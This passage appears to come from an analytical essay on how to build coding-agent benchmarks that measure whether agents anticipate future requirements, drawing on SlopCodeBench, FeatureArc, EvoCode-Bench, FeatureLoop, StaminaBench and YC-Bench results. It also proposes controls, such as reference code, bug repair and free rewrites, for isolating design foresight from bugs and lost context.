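A benchmark with few commitments could accurately reflect ordinary work, much of which is routine. *Codified Context* (2026) describes 283 agent sessions on one codebase over 70 days. About 87% went straight to implementing or debugging, and 13% followed a cycle of planning, executing and reviewing. Teams also postpone decisions on purpose, as the Poppendiecks advise, and many schemas never change. Developers who join an established project mostly work within other people's choices. Ernst and colleagues' respondents typically traced their troubles to decisions others had made years before.

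This evidence is suggestive at best. The 283 sessions come from a single project, and a programmer can make a commitment in a session without a plan, as the shop's programmer did in an hour. None of these studies measured what share of commitments senior people make, though they plausibly make most of the large ones. Even rare commitments can take up a lot of time later. The developers Besker and colleagues studied may have made few such decisions during their seven weeks, yet they lost almost a quarter of their time to technical debt, much of it presumably from earlier choices.

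Commitments probably also cluster at the start of projects. Suppose a project of 5,000 hours has ten commitments, eight of them in the first 100 hours. The average is 0.2 per 100 hours, but the rate is 8 per 100 hours at the start and about 0.04 per 100 hours afterwards. An agent that fixes issues in mature code would hardly ever face one, while an agent that starts new projects would face several each time. A single average would mislead anyone deciding which of these jobs to give an agent, so the reviewer should report the early hours separately.

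## How to build tasks in which agents bear the cost of early choices

A task designer can make the effects of early choices show up within a short task by dividing the work into checkpoints, where new requirements arrive and the agent extends the code it wrote earlier. Scores usually fall from one checkpoint to the next, but they can fall for reasons other than poor foresight.

### Four design rules

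The clearest rules come from Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, who wrote 36 programming problems with 196 checkpoints in all. In one problem, the agent builds a command-line program that searches source code:

1. Search Python files for exact text or for a regular expression, which is a pattern that matches text.
2. Search JavaScript and C++ files too.
3. Find code by its structure, using patterns with placeholders that match any name or expression.
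4. Add rules that select particular parts of the code, and fix the matches automatically.
5. Add Go, Rust and Java.

An agent can pass the first checkpoint by opening every Python file and running regular expressions on the text. Structural search later requires a parser, which turns source code into a tree of its grammatical parts, and a program built around plain text isn't designed to use one. An agent that separated language handling from the rest of the program at the start has less to change at checkpoints 2 and 5.

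The agent has to keep its own code. If the designer replaced that code with a reference solution at every checkpoint, the agent would never have to work with its own early decisions. An agent that adds features to a mature project doesn't have to work with its own early decisions either.

The instructions should specify only external behaviour. For the search program, they specify the command, the format of the rules file and the format of the results. Naming the functions or classes would make design decisions for the agent. Specifying only behaviour also lets the same tests run on any design, in any programming language.

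Task builders should hide the tests and their results from the agent. Tests that import particular modules reveal how the task's author would have divided the program, and an agent that can see failures can patch its code until they disappear. In SlopCodeBench, agents see only the written specification and a few examples.

Finally, later requirements have to be harder to meet if the agent's earlier choices were poor. Orlanski and colleagues dropped draft problems that did not test design decisions or that a leading agent could solve in one attempt. An agent should also be able to anticipate the difficulty, or the task measures luck. In the first specification of the search program, each rule has an optional list of languages in which "python" is the only permitted value, and every result must state its language. Those fields are pointless in a program that will only ever search Python, so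 a careful reader would expect more languages. But nothing hints at structural search, and according to the specification the program supports exactly two kinds of rule. An evaluator could fairly blame an agent for scattering Python-specific code through the program, but has less reason to blame it for relying on regular expressions.

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, estimated how much an agent could anticipate in FeatureLoop, their set of 61 tasks on 34 existing projects. They sorted the later requirements into 147 groups, of which 42 continued in a direction that earlier requests supported. For 16 of these, the earlier requests also narrowed down the behaviour enough that building it early carried little risk. Another 85 groups depended on something the user had not yet said or discovered. An agent can still leave room for changes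 it cannot specifically predict, but a designer who wants to test foresight should label requirements this way and report results on the foreseeable ones separately.

### Making checkpoints depend on each other

Splitting a large request into pieces does not make an agent deal with the consequences of its early choices. Wang and colleagues at Tencent tried splitting single feature requests into checkpoints before they built FeatureArc, their benchmark of features that grew over time. The checkpoints behaved largely as independent tasks, probably because people divide a finished design where its parts depend least on each other.

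For this reason, FeatureArc takes its checkpoints from project histories. On average, 54% of the files that a later checkpoint changes were also changed by an earlier one. This shows that an agent has to return to its earlier work, but not that a different early choice would have made the return easier. FeatureArc also breaks the second rule by specifying function names and signatures.

SWE-EVO, by contrast, requires an agent to implement an entire software release from a single specification, while tests check that earlier behaviour still works, according to *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). An agent that builds much of the release on a poor foundation can still suffer for it within the task. But it has all the requirements before it settles its design, so its score is weak evidence of how it handles uncertain future needs.

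### What happened on SlopCodeBench

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, the newest being GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each checkpoint began with a fresh conversation, and only the agent's files carried over. The agent had two hours per checkpoint and no spending limit.

No agent solved any problem end to end. GPT 5.5 had the highest strict pass rate, passing every test, including those from earlier checkpoints, at 14.8% of checkpoints. It passed all the new tests at 28.1% of checkpoints and all the core tests, which cover behaviour that the specification states or shows, at 66.8%. The highest core rate was 67.3%. The paper's text attributes this rate to Opus 4.5, but its results table lists it for Opus 4.6 and lists 57.7% for Opus 4.5.

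Across models, the core pass rate fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, while the average cost per checkpoint rose 2.2 times. Some of the cost increase may come from reading a longer program or from harder requirements. Nobody measured what the same checkpoints would have cost with a better early design.

They also measured how the code changed, using a quantity they call structural erosion. Each function gets a mass:

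mass = C × √L

where C is the function's cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through it, and L is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with complexity 20 and 100 lines, and nine functions with complexity 4 and 25 lines each. The long function has a mass of 200 and the others have 20 each, so erosion is 200/380, or 53%. If an agent adds a feature by putting five more branches and 21 more lines into the long function, erosion rises to 60%. If it writes a new function with complexity 5 and 25 lines, erosion falls to 49%.

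Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs. In a problem called forge, the main function that Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints. The agent had replaced a standard tool for reading command-line options with its own loop, which repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options.

To compare agents with people, Orlanski and colleagues applied the measure to 473 Python repositories. Average erosion was 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in the repositories. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or match a list of wasteful patterns, was 0.44 in the agents' code and 0.19 in the repositories. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects they could follow. Each step of an agent's run added about five times as much erosion as a step in a typical human project.

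The difference in levels is large, but the difference in speed is hard to interpret. Each human step is the change between two commits picked at random from a project's history, so it may cover a day's work or several years'. The repositories are also projects that people kept maintaining. Asking programmers to work through the same 36 problems would give a fairer comparison.

Erosion may also matter less than it seems. It had a correlation of −0.02 with the pass rate at the next checkpoint and 0.17 with that checkpoint's cost. The number of lines correlated more strongly with both, at −0.21 and 0.50. An agent's code can thus look much worse without making the next change noticeably less likely to succeed, at least over three to eight checkpoints.

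In a study of prompts, instructions to avoid bloated code and oversized functions lowered erosion by 34% to 58% with three OpenAI models. But the code still tended to get worse from one checkpoint to the next, and the strict pass rate fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points. With a second prompt, which told agents to plan before coding, the strict pass rate fell by 3.6 points. The two prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by 12% on average.

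Results from the planning prompt are weak evidence about foresight, because the prompt instructed agents to plan the current task and write the simple solution first, without mentioning later requirements. An agent that followed it exactly would have made the greedy choice at checkpoint 1 and cleaned up the code afterwards.

### Bugs, lost context and upkeep

A falling score can result from short-sighted designs or from ordinary mistakes that agents never fix. SlopCodeBench's strict score requires all earlier tests to keep passing, so one unfixed mistake at checkpoint 2 can make an agent fail every later checkpoint, even if its design is excellent.

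FeatureArc provides the best evidence on how earlier failures affect agents' later work. Wang and colleagues had agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, continue from their own code whether or not it had passed. Agents passed the tests of new behaviour at 70.2% of checkpoints that followed a success and at 22.6% of those that followed a failure. Hard tasks could produce such a gap by making agents fail repeatedly, so the researchers also compared agents at the same checkpoint of the same task, where the rates were 72.6% and 29.0%.

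Defects left over from earlier checkpoints contributed to 72.9% of later failures, and after a failed checkpoint agents missed the earlier error 94.9% of the time. When a checkpoint followed a failure and ended with the agent's own tests passing, it also passed the hidden tests of new behaviour only 24.5% of the time.

If early designs were becoming a burden, success should fall as a feature grows, even for agents that have made no mistakes so far. Among runs that had passed every earlier checkpoint, the pass rate stayed between 66.6% and 77.7% from the second checkpoint onward, with no downward trend. This points towards bugs as the cause of failures, but it does not rule out poor designs, because runs that pass the first three checkpoints mostly have easier tasks or better early choices.

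Lost context had a smaller effect. When a conversation grows too long, the scaffold replaces older parts of it with a summary. Pass rates were about 5 to 6 points lower at checkpoints where this happened than at comparable ones where it did not. By comparison, they were nearly 48 points lower at checkpoints that followed a failure than at those that followed a success. SlopCodeBench's agents lose the whole conversation at every checkpoint, so memory may matter more there. An agent may have had a good reason for a design but left no record of it for the next one.

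Agents can fail quickly on long sequences of requests even when foresight hardly matters. In *StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents built a small web server and then received 100 requests to change it. Each request combined five small changes, such as adding a field or renaming a type of record. A program generated the requests and the tests, and seven open models worked through 20 such sequences.

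The best model, GLM-5, lasted an average of 6.2 requests without any test results. It lasted 57 with detailed error messages and two retries per request, and 10.7 when the messages showed only that something had failed. The first failures were mostly errors in checking data, such as accepting an empty value where the instructions forbade one. Most of the damage seems to have been easy to repair once an agent knew where it was, since a design that could not accommodate the changes would have stopped the agents even with detailed error messages.

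The fourth explanation is poor upkeep: an agent chose a reasonable design and then let it deteriorate. The forge example seems to fit, since the first version used a standard tool and a later one dropped it. Better upkeep would have required looking at the existing code, but not predicting future requirements. The prompting study suggests that tidier code does not by itself raise the pass rate.

### Controls that isolate foresight

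A designer can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time and running the same agents again.

| Control | What it removes | What a better result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agent reference code at each checkpoint | Its own bugs and its own design | Something in its own code held it back |
| Repair the agent's bugs but keep its design | Its own bugs | Bugs caused some of the decline |
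| Show all later requirements at the start | Uncertainty about what will come | The agent can use foresight when it has the information |
| Let the agent rewrite its code for free | The cost of reversing early choices | The early design had become a burden |

Shen and colleagues tested 13 agents on EvoCode-Bench, which has 26 tasks with 5 to 15 checkpoints each. Every task includes at least one correction and one new requirement that conflicts with an old one. They scored the agents as they built on their own code and, as a control, scored them again at each checkpoint with all the earlier code replaced by a reference solution. Most agents scored 22 to 40 points higher with the reference code. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 44.0 on its own code and 78.9 on the reference code.

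These two scores are not directly comparable. When an agent works from its own code, it gets no credit for any checkpoint after its first failure, but it gets the best result of four attempts. When it works from the reference code, failing one checkpoint does not affect the next.

As a rough calculation, suppose a task has nine checkpoints and Opus 4.6 has a 78.9% chance of passing each, whichever code it starts from. Stopping at the first failure would then give an average score of about 37 if all four attempts failed at the same places, or about 74 if the attempts were independent. The measured score of 44 lies between the two, so the scoring rules alone could account for the whole gap. Opus 4.6's own designs may have done some harm, but the comparison doesn't show that they did.

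The reference code may also be better than any agent could be expected to write, because the engineers who wrote the early solutions also wrote the later requirements and may have planned for them. A fairer reference would come from someone who had seen only the requirements up to that point.

Replacing the agent's code with reference code removes both the agent's bugs and its design. To separate their effects, a person or a second agent can fix whatever fails the hidden tests at each checkpoint without changing the code's structure. Suppose an agent passes 30% of later checkpoints when building on its own code, 60% on the repaired code and 65% on reference code. Bugs then account for 30 points of the gap, and design for at most about 5. I have found no results from this control so far.

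One control is to give the agent the later requirements at the start. Feng and colleagues came close to running this control on FeatureLoop, where they gave 12 models the same final requirements in three ways. On average, the models completed 40.3% of tasks when they received all the requirements at once and worked in a single session, 51.6% when the requirements arrived step by step, and 64.1% when they also received reports of their failures. All 12 models did better with gradual requests than with the full list.

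Having the full list of requirements did not help the models, which shows that agents struggle with many requirements at once. It leaves open whether knowing later requirements improves their early choices, because models with the full list had one session for everything, while those that received requests one at a time could concentrate on each and return to the code several times. The tasks also began from existing projects, whose maintainers had already settled most of the architecture.

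A cleaner version would show one group of agents the full list at the start and still collect the work one checkpoint at a time. A second group would follow the same schedule without the list, so any difference between the groups would come from knowing what was ahead. The instructions should forbid agents from building later features early, and the designer should compare total cost as well as pass rates.

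**A free rewrite** gives the agent an extra session before a late checkpoint to restructure or replace its code, without counting the money or time against it. If the agent then passes more often than one without the extra session, or spends less on the next change, its old design was getting in the way. The cost of the extra session also directly measures the reversal cost. No study that ran this control has turned up.

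SlopCodeBench agents could rewrite their programs at any time within the two-hour limit without lowering their pass rates. Since agents can now translate large programs quickly, as the Bun port showed, a designer who wants early choices to matter should set one budget for the whole sequence. An agent that has $15 for five checkpoints and spends $10 on a rewrite at the third then has at most $5 left for the last two.

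### Checking the task before testing agents

These controls are useful only if the task contains a choice worth thinking about. Orlanski and colleagues reasonably expect an agent that hard-codes one language in the search program to face repeated rewrites, but their paper does not compare how much work that design and the alternative require. Designers' expectations can be wrong. Sagenschneider found that the more concentrated of his two architectures took less work to extend over 60 changes.

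A designer can measure the gain by building the first checkpoint in two ways and extending both. The online shop's order function is a convenient task for this. At checkpoint 1 the agent writes the function, and it can read in the project's documents that the shop is negotiating with a large wholesaler. At checkpoints 2 to 5 it adds reports, exports and emails that use the orders. At checkpoint 6 the wholesaler has joined, the shop has two million orders, and the program has to run in limited memory.

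Suppose the designer writes one version that returns the whole list and another that adds the helper, then has the same agent extend each several times. The average costs below are invented.

| | Whole list | Helper |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | $2 | $4 |
| Checkpoints 2 to 5 | $16 | $16 |
| Checkpoint 6 | $20 | $2 |
| Total | $38 | $22 |

The helper saves $16, so the task rewards foresight if the agent can act on the hint about the wholesaler. If the two totals were within a dollar or two of each other, the designer should change the last checkpoint or drop the task. With a single budget of $30, the agent with the helper can finish, but the agent with the whole list probably cannot.

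In some tasks, the more general design should bring no benefit, or an agent that always builds the most general version will do well. A designer can pair the shop task with a version for a closed archive of 200 orders, where checkpoint 6 requires something unrelated to size and the $2 spent on the helper is wasted. As with the importer, an agent that works out the consequences will choose differently in the two versions.

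### Simulated settings

In a simulation, the designer knows every rule and can compute the best early choice. The agent also writes no code, so coding errors by the agent cannot explain a low score.

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) has an agent run a simulated startup for one year, starting with $200,000. The agent chooses contracts, assigns employees to them and pays monthly salaries. Several of its choices have lasting effects. Every completed contract raises the salaries of the employees who worked on it, and no later decision lowers them. Repeated work for one client builds that client's trust, which cuts the work needed for its future contracts by up to half. It also slightly reduces trust with all the other clients. Missing a deadline costs 35% of the contract's price.

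Each of 12 models played three times. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million, GLM-5 with $1.21 million and GPT-5.4 with over $1 million. Seven models ended below their starting capital, and some went bankrupt. Good and bad runs could be told apart after about 60 simulated days. The best models had concentrated on one or two clients early, and the growing trust let them finish more contracts each month. Models that spread their work among many clients benefited little from this, while the salaries they paid kept rising.

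About a third of the clients secretly increase the work after the agent accepts a contract, and they account for 47% of the bankruptcies. The agent cannot recognise these clients in advance and can only remember that their contracts failed. It sees only the last 20 turns of its conversation and has to use a notebook to remember anything older. Notebook use was the strongest predictor of success, which suggests that the benchmark largely measures record keeping rather than lookahead in the early choice of clients.

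He and colleagues also defined a greedy player, which always takes the best-paid contract available and assigns every employee to it. Comparing a model with this player shows whether the model does better than a greedy strategy. To measure the value of foresight in the simulation, a designer would also need a player that knows all the rules and searches for the best plan. This is possible in principle because the rules are deterministic, though searching a full year of decisions would take a lot of computing. A designer could also hand a failing company to a stronger player at day 60, which is the same check as having someone finish a saved copy of a failed attempt.

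Searching a map of one-way roads is simpler and also removes the memory problem. Suppose an agent makes ten moves and earns points for each, and the map shows the points for every road from the start. At the first fork, the left road is worth 3 points and the right road is worth 1. Every later road is worth 1 point on the left and 2 on the right. An agent that always picks the next road with the most points goes left and earns 12 points, but going right would have earned it 19. After the first move, the agent cannot recover the 7-point difference.

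The designer can then make the choice reversible by adding a way back that takes two moves and pays nothing. An agent that returns after its first move collects 17, and one that returns after five moves collects 13. After six moves, the agent gains nothing by going back. The designer can set the reversal cost exactly by changing the length of the way back, and can control how much the agent could have known by hiding the payments beyond the next few roads.

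A good score on such a map shows that a model can look ahead when it has a complete list of the consequences. A programmer designing an interface first has to work out what the consequences might be, so the map tests only part of the skill that the search program or the shop task requires.
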